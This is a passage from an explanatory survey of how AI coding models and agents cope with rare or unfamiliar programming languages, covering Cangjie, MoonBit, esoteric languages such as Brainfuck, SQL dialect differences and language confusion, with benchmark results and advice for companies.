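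The Cangjie summary worked better than the MoonBit and Gleam manuals, partly because the tasks differed. On HumanEval alone, the six models scored between 39% and 67% with the summary, while Qwen2.5-Coder scored 32.5% with the MoonBit manual. All six are also newer and much larger than Qwen2.5-Coder, and stronger models tend to make better use of material in the prompt. A company can try a summary first at very little cost, but the gain may be smaller on hard problems or with a small model.

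GPT-5 did best as an agent, but it needed far more tokens. About 99% of them were input, because the agent kept rereading the documentation and its own earlier work. In a revised version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the best agent cost 10 to 120 times as much as a single prompt. They also found that asking for ten answers, with the syntax summary in the prompt, gave most of the agent's advantage at a much lower cost, provided that tests were available to pick out a correct answer.

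Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder did worse as agents working from the full documentation than when they were given the summary, apparently because they were poor at deciding what to look up. An agent that also had the summary, which is much like the skill files for q, might have done better at lower cost.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models already knew how to solve the problems and lacked only Cangjie's syntax, since almost every program that compiled also passed its tests. That match is surprisingly close. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, 5 to 8% of the programs that agents wrote from descriptions compiled but then failed, so the compile figures in *CangjieBench* may miss some programs of this kind. However, the revised version of *CangjieBench* also sorts the failures by cause, and direct generation failed almost entirely on syntax.

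### Better tools for weaker models

Shen and colleagues built an agent for learning an unfamiliar language. It can browse the documentation's table of contents, search by meaning instead of exact words, and look up a type by name. It can also run small pieces of code to check how something works and test a finished program. It has up to 15 steps in total and is scored on a separate set of hidden tests.

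The table gives results on 155 HumanEval exercises adapted to Cangjie. For the middle column, the model could search the documentation up to five times but couldn't run any code.

| Model | No help | Repeated search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Here all three models did best as agents. Without the tools for running code, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, and removing semantic search had the same effect. The agent therefore needed both documentation and a way to check its understanding. These models are newer than Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, so better tools explain only part of the difference from the agents in *CangjieBench*.

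Shen and colleagues also argue that their agent beats fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models they compare it with are much smaller. A model with about 7 billion weights, trained to translate Java into Cangjie, solved 61.2% of 165 translation tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved none without help and 64.2% as an agent. A small trained model may be the better choice for a company with a lot of Java to convert, since it does almost as well.

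### When existing code gets in the way

A company that adopts a new language often has old programs to convert. In *CangjieBench*, models often did worse at translating a Python program into Cangjie than at writing one from a description, even though the Python program already solved the problem. With the syntax summary, GPT-5 solved 67.1% of the HumanEval tasks from a description but only 45.1% from a Python solution. Four of the other five models also had a lower average when translating, and the fifth had the same average for both.

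Cheng and colleagues think the models copied Python conventions line by line, although Cangjie requires fixed types and Python doesn't. This would be interference. Another possible cause is that the translation prompts apparently contained only Python, while the written descriptions included the function's first line in Cangjie, with the correct types. A model that had to choose the types itself could write a sensible program that didn't fit the tests, as probably happened with some of the ABAP tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

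Agents were much less affected. GPT-5's score as an agent was almost the same for both kinds of task, and Kimi K2 did slightly better with the Python version. Shen and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though their translation tasks started from Java and used different exercises. After a single search of the documentation, Qwen3-Max solved 46.5% of tasks from a description and 23.0% of translations. As an agent, it solved 73.5% and 72.1%. An agent can compile its program, so it can find and fix many of the mistakes it carries over from the old language.

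### Larger programs and newer models

All of these exercises fit in a single file. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on two Cangjie projects with several files, every model had a success rate close to zero. The models couldn't work out the syntax or keep the files consistent with one another.

Newer agents have written much larger programs in MoonBit. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from MoonBit's own developers, has 22 tasks that each need 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, such as writing a ZIP decoder or a C parser. The agent receives the official specification, a fixed interface and 10% of the tests. It can submit its program repeatedly, and each time it learns whether the program passed the hidden tests.

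In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex 17, Claude Opus 4.6 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 10. Six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted only the six easiest tasks, and none completed more than two. A model fails a task if it fails any one of the task's tests, so Kimi K2.5 completed only two of the easy tasks even though it passed 92% of all their tests.

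The developers have an interest in showing that AI works well with MoonBit. They also didn't set the same tasks in Python, so it's unclear how many of the failures were due to the language. Even so, GPT-4o and o3-mini had solved only about 1% of short but hard MoonBit exercises without help. Better reasoning is only part of the explanation for the improvement, because the agents had specifications, a compiler and many attempts, and models released in 2026 may have seen more MoonBit in training.

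The study of Gleam and MoonBit appeared in June 2026, but it tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Its scores for models working without help are therefore out of date, and nobody has repeated its comparison of remedies on a current model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were tested on Cangjie, were also released in 2025. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

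## Esoteric languages, with and without a coding agent

The designers of Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie wanted programmers to use them at work. Esoteric languages are also rare in training data, but their inventors made them as jokes, puzzles or experiments, and many are deliberately awkward.

Brainfuck, the best-known esoteric language, has eight commands, each a single character. A program works on a row of memory cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The program `++>+++<[->+<]` adds 2 and 3.

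| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `++` | Puts 2 in the first cell |
| `>+++` | Moves right and puts 3 in the second cell |
| `<` | Moves back to the first cell |
| `[->+<]` | Takes 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second, until the first cell is 0 |

The second cell now holds 5, but the program hasn't printed anything. The print command outputs the character whose code is in the cell. The code for the digit 5 is 53, so the program first has to add 48. A result above 9 needs more than one digit, and a result above 255 doesn't fit in a cell. Reading two whole numbers and printing their sum takes one line of Python but can take thousands of characters of Brainfuck.

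Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid. This one also adds 2 and 3:

```
>23+v
@  .<
```

Execution starts at the top left and moves right. The program stores 2 and 3, and `+` replaces them with their sum. Then `v` sends execution down and `<` sends it left, where `.` prints the 5 and `@` ends the program. Moving one character can change the route and therefore what the program does.

In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Shakespeare programs look like plays, with the calculations written as characters' lines. Unlambda has functions but no variables.

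Researchers use these languages because AI developers have no commercial reason to train models on them. Each one can express any calculation that Python can, and anyone can run it for free. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop study, used four others (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815) to test whether models could work out an unfamiliar grammar and use documentation.

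### Models working from a prompt

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests five models on 80 problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. There are 20 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. An easy one is to add two whole numbers, and one of the hardest is to find the longest increasing series in a list. A program has to pass six tests with exactly the right output.

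The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 0 to 11%. The table shows how many problems each model solved with its best prompting method. Model names are those used in the May version.

| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
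| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All the solved problems were easy. The prompts included documentation for the language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 went from solving two problems to seven in Befunge-98, but most other scores changed by one problem or not at all.

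The most successful method ran the program, showed the model what went wrong in each test, and let it revise its answer up to five times. This produced the top score, nine problems solved in Befunge-98. Adding a second model to comment on the errors didn't help, probably because that model was also weak in the language.

The failures differed between languages. Sharma and Chopra found that only 15 to 20% of Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs had invalid syntax, and a larger share ran but gave the wrong result. Almost every Whitespace and Unlambda program was invalid. Models asked for Whitespace often wrote visible characters, even when the prompt told them not to.

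It's unclear which models produced these scores. The best score for each model in each language is the same in the March and May versions, but the March version lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 where the May version lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The newer models are unlikely to have matched the older ones so exactly.

The March version also included two coding agents. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 10. Each solved 7 in Befunge-98.

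### The same problems with newer agents

Three months later, agents did far better. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
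|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

"Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason at great length. GPT-5.4 mini ran at a medium setting, so model size alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The Kimi result may come from an older model, because the technical settings list Kimi K2 Thinking instead of K2.5.

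The scores are stable. Sharma and colleagues ran every agent three times in each language, and the three totals never differed by more than two problems. When they ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a different agent program, each model solved only one or two fewer problems.

Agents had also done much better than single answers in q, but the difference here is larger. Several conditions changed at once.

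| | Prompted models | Agents in June |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Never, or after each of up to five revisions | As often as the agent wanted |
| Inputs for these runs | The six scoring tests, with the right answers | Inputs the agent made up |
| Scored attempts | The final program only | Up to three per problem |
| Material from earlier problems | None | All the agent's files and notes |
| Other programming languages | Not available | Available for writing tools |

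One of these differences favoured the prompted models, since the agents never saw the scoring tests. But an agent could spend a long time on a problem and reuse what it had built for the first problem on the other 79.

Access to tools can't explain the whole improvement, because the March agents could also run their programs and kept their context from one problem to the next. The June agents used newer models and were told to keep working until they had solved a problem or used all three attempts. Nobody has run the March models under the June conditions, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

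### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The logs show that the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in their instructions suggested it.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, which could be negative or have several digits. Its first program, 1,884 characters long, failed. Opus then wrote a set of Python functions for producing Brainfuck and used them to generate a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It used the same functions for later problems. (A transcript of another session, under looser rules, tells the story slightly differently. There, the failed program came from a first, simpler generator that couldn't handle large or negative numbers.)

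A much simplified function of this kind might look like this:

```
def add(a, b):
    right = ">" * (b - a)
    left = "<" * (b - a)
    return "[-" + right + "+" + left + "]"
```

The function `add(a, b)` produces Brainfuck code that adds the number in cell a to cell b, further to the right. `add(0, 1)` gives `[->+<]`, the loop from the earlier example, and `add(0, 4)` gives `[->>>>+<<<<]`. The model no longer has to count arrows, and a mistake in the function needs fixing only once. Opus's functions also kept track of the pointer, reserved cells for each number and stored large numbers one digit per cell. GPT-5.4 built a similar set of tools.

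Both agents had in effect written a small compiler, so they could do most of the programming in a language they used well. The weaker agents tended to edit the Brainfuck directly, try one example and submit.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much this technique mattered by prohibiting it. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores also fell sharply in Befunge-98. The technique also worked in languages other than Python. When the models had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

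The drop probably overstates the value of generating code, because the team enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line. The agents could also have used it for other tasks, such as checking a program automatically on many inputs. Even so, both agents solved more than twice as many Brainfuck problems without a generator as the March agents had solved with all their tools.

The team limits its conclusion to Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but generators were probably important in Whitespace too. Opus wrote one before its first Whitespace problem and used it from then on. It could then write readable instructions such as "push" and "add" and have Python produce the spaces and tabs. This would help explain why four of the six agents solved at least 70 problems in a language where every prompted model had scored zero.

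### Advice and helper code for weaker agents

To test whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of writing a generator, the team gave three of them written advice based mainly on Opus's work. The advice was to generate the code with Python, store numbers as separate digits, and test unusual inputs. In another version of the experiment, the agents also received a library of helper code, but no solutions to any of the problems.

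| Agent's model | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had solved without help. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the tools but not build them reliably. Haiku 4.5 couldn't do much even with the library.

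The team based the library on sessions in which stronger agents had worked on these same 80 problems. It contains no answers, but it includes operations that the problems often require, such as arithmetic on long numbers. It might help less with other tasks.

The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The only helper file listed for that language is a simulator that runs Befunge programs, and the agents could already run them without it. Yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems with the simulator, up from 11. Having it as Python code may have made it easier to examine a program step by step, but the experiment doesn't show why it helped so much.

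More chances to run code didn't make up for weak methods. As the number of runs allowed per problem rose from three to unlimited, Opus improved, Haiku stayed near the bottom, and Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used.

### Memorisation and reasoning

When EsoLang-Bench came out, its creators concluded that the low scores expose a reliance on memorised training data in place of genuine programming reasoning (*EsoLang-Bench* website). Sharma and Chopra argue that each problem needs the same steps in any language, so if a model can solve it in Python but not in Brainfuck, its success in Python must depend on having seen so much Python.

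These languages are hard by design, so low scores in them may not show that a model has only memorised Python. Even a person who understands a problem perfectly can lose count of the arrows in a long Brainfuck program. The benchmark has no scores from human programmers for comparison.

The results from rare but ordinary languages suggest that both rarity and difficulty matter. Models without help also failed almost all the hard exercises in Gleam and MoonBit, which aren't awkward by design, so rarity can produce very low scores by itself. But a short syntax summary was enough for GPT-5 to solve about half of the Cangjie exercises, while models failed almost everything in EsoLang-Bench even though its prompts included documentation. The comparison is rough because the models and exercises were different, but a language designed for everyday use seems much easier to pick up from a description.

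In the May revision, the two researchers answered the objection by pointing out that AI systems had solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero. They also noted that invalid syntax was most common in the rarest languages. They accepted that proof would require a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language that some models had seen more of than others. The new abstract no longer mentions memorisation and describes the benchmark as a test of unfamiliar languages.

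The comparison with mathematics isn't convincing, because the two are difficult in different ways. A hard proof needs good ideas, usually in a notation the model knows well. Adding two numbers in Brainfuck needs no new idea, but it takes thousands of symbols without once losing track of the pointer's position. Most of the Brainfuck programs were valid but incorrect, which fits this explanation. The pattern in syntax errors is better evidence that training data matters, though it isn't strong, because it comes from only five very different languages.

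The agent results are strong evidence that the models were doing more than repeating what they had memorised. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in languages with little public code. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both came out before EsoLang-Bench was published in March, so they are unlikely to have seen its solutions in training. They also had to detect that their first approach was failing, design a better one and correct it through testing.

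Training data still mattered, because the agents succeeded by moving most of the work into languages they had seen often. The results also support a weaker version of the original claim, that a good score in Python doesn't show how well a model will adapt to another language. Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5.4 xhigh 78.2% on the Python bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, but they were 75 points apart in the esoteric languages.

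### What carries over to a company's internal language

Sharma and colleagues present their languages as stand-ins for companies' private languages, configuration formats and programming interfaces. The comparison is fair in one respect, since an agent facing a private language also has to learn most of its rules from documentation and experiments.

But the experiments gave the agent unusually convenient conditions. Each language had a complete description and a program that let the agent run code immediately, any number of times. A company's internal language may have outdated documentation, and testing a change may require a shared system or another team's permission. The tasks were also short exercises with one correct output, while a company's developers usually have to change existing programs and may disagree about what the new version should do.

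Generated code is also a problem for a company whose programmers have to read and change it for years, whereas nobody has to maintain the 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that Opus produced. A generator suits configuration files that people rarely edit by hand. For other code, the company would have to make sure that programmers edit the Python generator and not its output.

A generator would probably help less with internal languages anyway. Most of them have named variables and functions, so a model doesn't need Python to keep track of memory cells. Shakespeare also has named characters and sentence-like instructions, and the strongest agents could write it directly.

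The helper library is the more useful idea for a company. A strong model or an experienced employee could write tested functions for the most common operations in the internal language, and a cheaper model could then build on them. The company would still have to test the cheaper model with the library, because some models, like Haiku 4.5, may gain almost nothing from it.

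## SQL dialects and confusion between similar languages

Models have seen far more of the database query language SQL than of Brainfuck or MoonBit. But each database system has its own SQL dialect, so a model may still write a common dialect when the user needs another one. Similarly, it may write standard ABAP when the user needs ABAP Cloud, the restricted variant.

### One query in three databases

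Suppose a user wants the three largest orders from a table called `orders`. Each of the queries below fails in at least one of PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server.

| Query | PostgreSQL | Oracle 19c | SQL Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 3` | Works | Error | Error |
| `SELECT TOP 3 id FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC` | Error | Error | Works |
| `SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC FETCH FIRST 3 ROWS ONLY` | Works | Works | Error |
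| `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE ROWNUM <= 3 ORDER BY amount DESC` | Error | Wrong result | Error |
| `SELECT id FROM (SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY amount DESC) WHERE ROWNUM <= 3` | Error | Works, but outdated | Error |

Oracle numbers the rows before it sorts them, so the shorter query with `ROWNUM` takes whichever three orders Oracle reads first and sorts only those. Oracle programmers used to avoid this by sorting in an inner query, as in the last row of the table. That still works, but `FETCH FIRST`, which Oracle added in 2013, is clearer.

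A dialect mistake can therefore produce an error message, a wrong result, or a correct query in an outdated style. An error message is a nuisance, but the user or agent can see that something needs fixing. Outdated style makes a query harder to read and maintain. A wrong result is the most dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. Many people ask a model for SQL because they can't write it themselves, and they could easily put the wrong figures in a report.

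A query can also be valid in two dialects but mean different things. Suppose orders 1 to 5 have the amounts 50, 80, none, 20 and 70. In SQLite, a small database system that most tests use, the query with `LIMIT 3` returns orders 2, 5 and 1, because SQLite puts missing values last when it sorts from high to low. PostgreSQL puts them first, so it returns orders 3, 2 and 5, listing the order with no amount as the largest. `LIKE 'london%'` finds London in SQLite but not in PostgreSQL, where `LIKE` is case-sensitive. `7/2` is 3 in PostgreSQL but 3.5 in Oracle.

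### The same questions in several dialects

Researchers isolate the effect of the dialect by asking the same questions about the same data and changing only the database system. Most start from BIRD, whose 1,534 public test questions cover 11 databases, or from Spider, an older and easier set. Both come with reference queries written for SQLite.

In *PolySQL*, Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026) copied such databases into five other systems and gave 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the same 300 questions in each dialect. On average, the models answered 49% of the questions correctly in SQLite, 38% in PostgreSQL and MySQL, 37% in ClickHouse, and 35% in Snowflake and BigQuery. *PolySQL* reports an average drop of 10.1%, though its scores for the individual models imply about 12 points. The models' ranking also changed with the dialect. Llama 3.1 405B shared second place in SQLite but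 came ninth in Snowflake.

The team then had a language model classify the queries that were correct in SQLite but failed elsewhere. It attributed 61% of these failures to faulty logic and only 8% to dialect syntax. The team's rules count treating a date as a plain number as a logic error even if the database rejects the query, so the 61% may include queries that never returned a result.

*UniQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 dialects and provides a reference query in each one for every BIRD question. The study tested 13 models, with one attempt per question. The table shows results for four models in five of the dialects.

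| Model | SQLite | PostgreSQL | SQL Server | Oracle | Teradata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 55.0% | 56.3% | 63.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 53.6% | 55.6% | 34.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 53.8% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 49.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 22.4% | 21.1% | 31.2% | 15.5% |

Every model did badly in Teradata, a system for large company databases. Gao and colleagues suggest that models have seen little of it in training, while Oracle has plenty of public documentation. Surprisingly, nine of the 13 models did better in Oracle than in SQLite, including weak ones such as Llama 3 8B, so something about the Oracle version of the test may make it easier. Gemini's low Oracle score could come from one mistake repeated in many queries.

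Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 20% of the questions correctly in all 16 SQL dialects. Of the questions it got right in SQLite, it got 34% right in every other dialect too.

*Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (Royer, Oester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores, which are results on BIRD for three models from the first half of 2026.

| Model | SQLite | PostgreSQL | MySQL | ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
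| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 65.8% | 67.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 65.8% | 65.2% | 58.0% |

The loss is now small in PostgreSQL and MySQL but still 9 to 10 points in ClickHouse, a system for analysing large amounts of data. On the easier Spider questions, GPT-5.5's four scores were within 2 points of one another. Gemini lost more than 12 points in PostgreSQL on the same questions, so a strong model can have an unexpected weakness even in a very common dialect.

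Part of the gap in such tests can come from the scoring. If two clients tie for the highest spending, a query for the top client may return either one, and the result may differ between databases. Royer and colleagues wrote a comparison that accepts both. To check it, they converted BIRD's reference queries into another form and back into SQLite, which should leave the results unchanged. Under BIRD's usual comparison, 17% of the results counted as wrong, but only 3% did under theirs. The comparison in *PolySQL* doesn't allow for ties, so the gap it reports is probably somewhat too large.

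Other tests ask a model to translate a working query into another dialect, as companies need to do when they change database systems. PARROT, by Zhou and colleagues, has 598 examples in eight dialects. *RISE* (2026) includes 99 queries from an industry-standard test, some more than 100 lines long. COBOL also has dialects, but Cosine's 2026 benchmark gives each model a single COBOL score, so it doesn't show whether the dialect matters.

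### How often a query runs but gives a wrong result

In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured separately how many queries ran and how many were correct. They collected 2,218 questions whose reference queries fail in at least one of six database systems, and told the models which tables and columns to use. The table compares DIN-SQL, an older prompting method, with their own system, Dial, both using the model Qwen3-Max.

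| Method and database | Error | Ran, wrong result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL, PostgreSQL | 30.9% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| DIN-SQL, SQL Server | 26.3% | 33.6% | 40.1% |
| DIN-SQL, Oracle | 33.3% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| Dial, PostgreSQL | 1.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Dial, SQL Server | 1.0% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Dial, Oracle | 0.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |

Dial removed nearly all the error messages, and about half of the queries that had failed became correct. But the share of queries that ran but gave a wrong result rose to almost half. Most of these wrong results probably have little to do with the dialect, since Dial also got 41% wrong in SQLite. The fact that a query runs is therefore weak evidence that its result is right.

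The nearest measure of style is the share of dialect-specific functions in the reference query that also appear in the model's query. In Oracle, this share was 77% for Dial and 53% for DIN-SQL. A query can be correct without these functions, so a low share may only mean that the model wrote more general SQL.

### Training on dialects

Before general models became this good at SQL, researchers tried to train a specialised model for each dialect. They could get training data by translating existing SQLite examples, but the translations contain few of the functions that make the target dialect useful. *SQL-GEN* (Pourreza, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead used a model to write new examples from online tutorials.

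The researchers made templates by removing the table and column names from simple queries. They gave the model a template and a tutorial on one function, such as a BigQuery date function, and it wrote a more complex template that drew on the tutorial. The model then filled in names from a real database and wrote a matching question. Software ran each query, and a different model checked that the question, query and result matched.

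On Pagila, a set of real PostgreSQL queries, training on this data raised Code Llama 7B's score from 23.9% to 39.1%. Training it instead on BIRD examples translated into PostgreSQL lowered its score to 19.6%. The stronger Codestral 22B scored 50% before training and between 50% and 52% after. Judging by the scores, Pagila seems to have only 46 questions, so Code Llama answered seven more correctly and Codestral at most one more.

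A company with several database systems would need several such specialists, so the team also merged three of them into one model. Each layer had a separate block of weights from each specialist, and a small router chose among the blocks for every token. The team set up the routers with keywords typical of each dialect, then briefly trained the merged model on all three dialects. The merged model averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.8% for an ordinary model trained on the three dialects together. With so few test questions, this is only weak evidence that merging helps.

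Training on one dialect can also interfere with performance in another. *ExeSQL* describes a way to train models on queries checked by running them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the MySQL version, 84% of its queries ran in MySQL but only 5.5% ran in Oracle.

### Guides, translation and database checks

Naming the database system and its version in the prompt is easy and removes some of the guesswork. For example, Oracle 19c accepts `FETCH FIRST`, but Oracle 11g doesn't. However, models still made mistakes in these tests even though every prompt named the dialect.

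A short guide to the dialect doesn't eliminate the gap either. Perlitz and colleagues put five rules for the dialect in every prompt, covering matters such as date functions and quotation marks, and still found that models did worse than in SQLite. They didn't test the models without the rules, so the rules may have helped somewhat. A syntax summary made a much larger difference in Cangjie, probably because the models had learned almost none of that language beforehand.

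The model can also write queries in the dialect it knows best and have ordinary software translate them. Zhang and colleagues had Agentar-Scale-SQL, a specialised SQL system, write queries for SQLite, then converted them with the free translation program SQLGlot. Compared with writing each dialect directly, accuracy rose by about 10 points in MySQL and 11 in SQL Server, but by only about 1 in PostgreSQL and Oracle. Translation programs also fail on many complex queries. When Perlitz and colleagues used SQLGlot to convert reference queries, only 41% of the converted queries ran.

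A more reliable approach is to have the model write something that is easier to translate into each dialect. *Dialect-SQL* (Shi et al., 2025) has the model write code for a library that can generate queries for several databases. Royer and colleagues have it write a query plan, which lists the steps of the query without the syntax of any dialect. For the three largest orders, the steps would be to read the table, sort it by amount from high to low, keep three rows and return their `id`. A program then converts the plan into SQL for each database, including the adjustments for missing values and capital letters.

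With plans, GPT-5.5 scored between 62.6% and 64.9% in all four dialects. That is almost 5 points better than without plans in ClickHouse, but slightly worse in the other three. Plans require about 1,685 output tokens per query instead of 319, and most of them are reasoning. At $10 per million output tokens, a query would cost 1.7 cents instead of 0.3. Small models can't write plans without training. Ministral 8B fell from 53.3% to 15.7% in SQLite when it used plans, but reached 64.5% after fine-tuning on them, compared with 61.2% after fine-tuning on SQL. Switching to plans might make sense for a company with several database systems, but there is little reason to do so if it uses only PostgreSQL.

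Running the query on the real database is the best way to find syntax errors. Dial does this after looking up the relevant functions in the documentation. If the database rejects a query, Dial uses the error message to find the rule the query broke. It then compares the repaired query with a plan of the original request, because a repair aimed only at removing the error may drop a condition the user asked for. In a separate test on 300 questions, the repair stage raised the share of queries that ran from 89.7% to 99.7%. It added 9 seconds to the 19 that each question already took.

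Some differences between dialects produce wrong results without an error, so checking that a query runs won't catch them. Users could catch several by testing the query on a small table where they know the right answer, with a missing value, a tie and names capitalised in different ways.

### Answers in the wrong programming language

Sometimes a model switches to another programming language altogether. In one example from *Programming Language Confusion* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2025), a prompt asked for a Java function to find the last two digits of a factorial, and Code Llama answered in Python. When the user names no language, models often default to Python even where it's a poor choice. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Python was the most used language in 23 of 40 cases where models started projects that needed very fast code.

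Moumoula and colleagues tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1 Mini, and used software to identify the language of each answer. The table shows how often six of them used the requested language on two collections of exercises. For some models, the team also tested a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, and the table includes those results.

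| Model | BabelCode | BabelCode, quantised | HumanEval-XL | HumanEval-XL, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.6% | – | 100.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | – | 100.0% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 86.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Code Llama 13B | 87.0% | 73.6% | 96.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 74.3% | 51.9% | 93.1% | 68.9% |

When StarCoder2 answered in the wrong language, it used Python about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini most often used Java. Models also tended to confuse related languages, writing Java when asked for C# and JavaScript when asked for TypeScript. Some of the TypeScript cases may be harmless, because most JavaScript is also valid TypeScript. Nearly all the wrong-language programs had valid syntax in the language the model used, so a programmer could at first mistake them for good answers.

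The team attributes the better results on HumanEval-XL to prompts that clearly name the programming language. This explanation is plausible, but the exercises and languages also differ, and nobody tested the models on the same exercises with and without the language named. In translation tasks, whose prompts also name the language, every full-precision model used the correct language at least 98% of the time. The human language of the request made little difference, usually less than 3 points across 23 languages.

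Quantisation did the most harm to models that were already prone to confusion. A company that runs a small model on its own computers should therefore test the quantised copy it will use.

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) also describes models that write in the right language but use a method or operator as if it behaved the way it does in another. For instance, `7/2` is 3.5 in Python but 3 in Java, so a Java program that averages integers this way can compile and still give the wrong number. This confusion may also have contributed to the poor results from translating Python into Cangjie.

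## Choosing and testing a coding assistant for a specialised language

Suppose an insurance company has two million lines of code in a proprietary language and wants a coding assistant for the 30 programmers who maintain it. Nobody publishes scores for its language, and scores for other languages are a poor guide because a model can do well in one rare language and badly in another, so the company has to run its own trials. It should start with the cheapest, because each trial produces something the next one needs, and it can stop once the results are good enough.

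### The order of trials

The company should first try a current general model in a coding agent that can compile and run its code. Running code brought some of the largest gains in ABAP, q and the esoteric languages, and setting it up may take only days if the compiler works from a command line. Setting the model to reason for longer is even easier. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models in August on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The cheap GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73% of its runs at the default reasoning setting, about 86% at a higher setting and 89% at the next one up. The cost of all 63 runs rose from $0.91 to $2.34.

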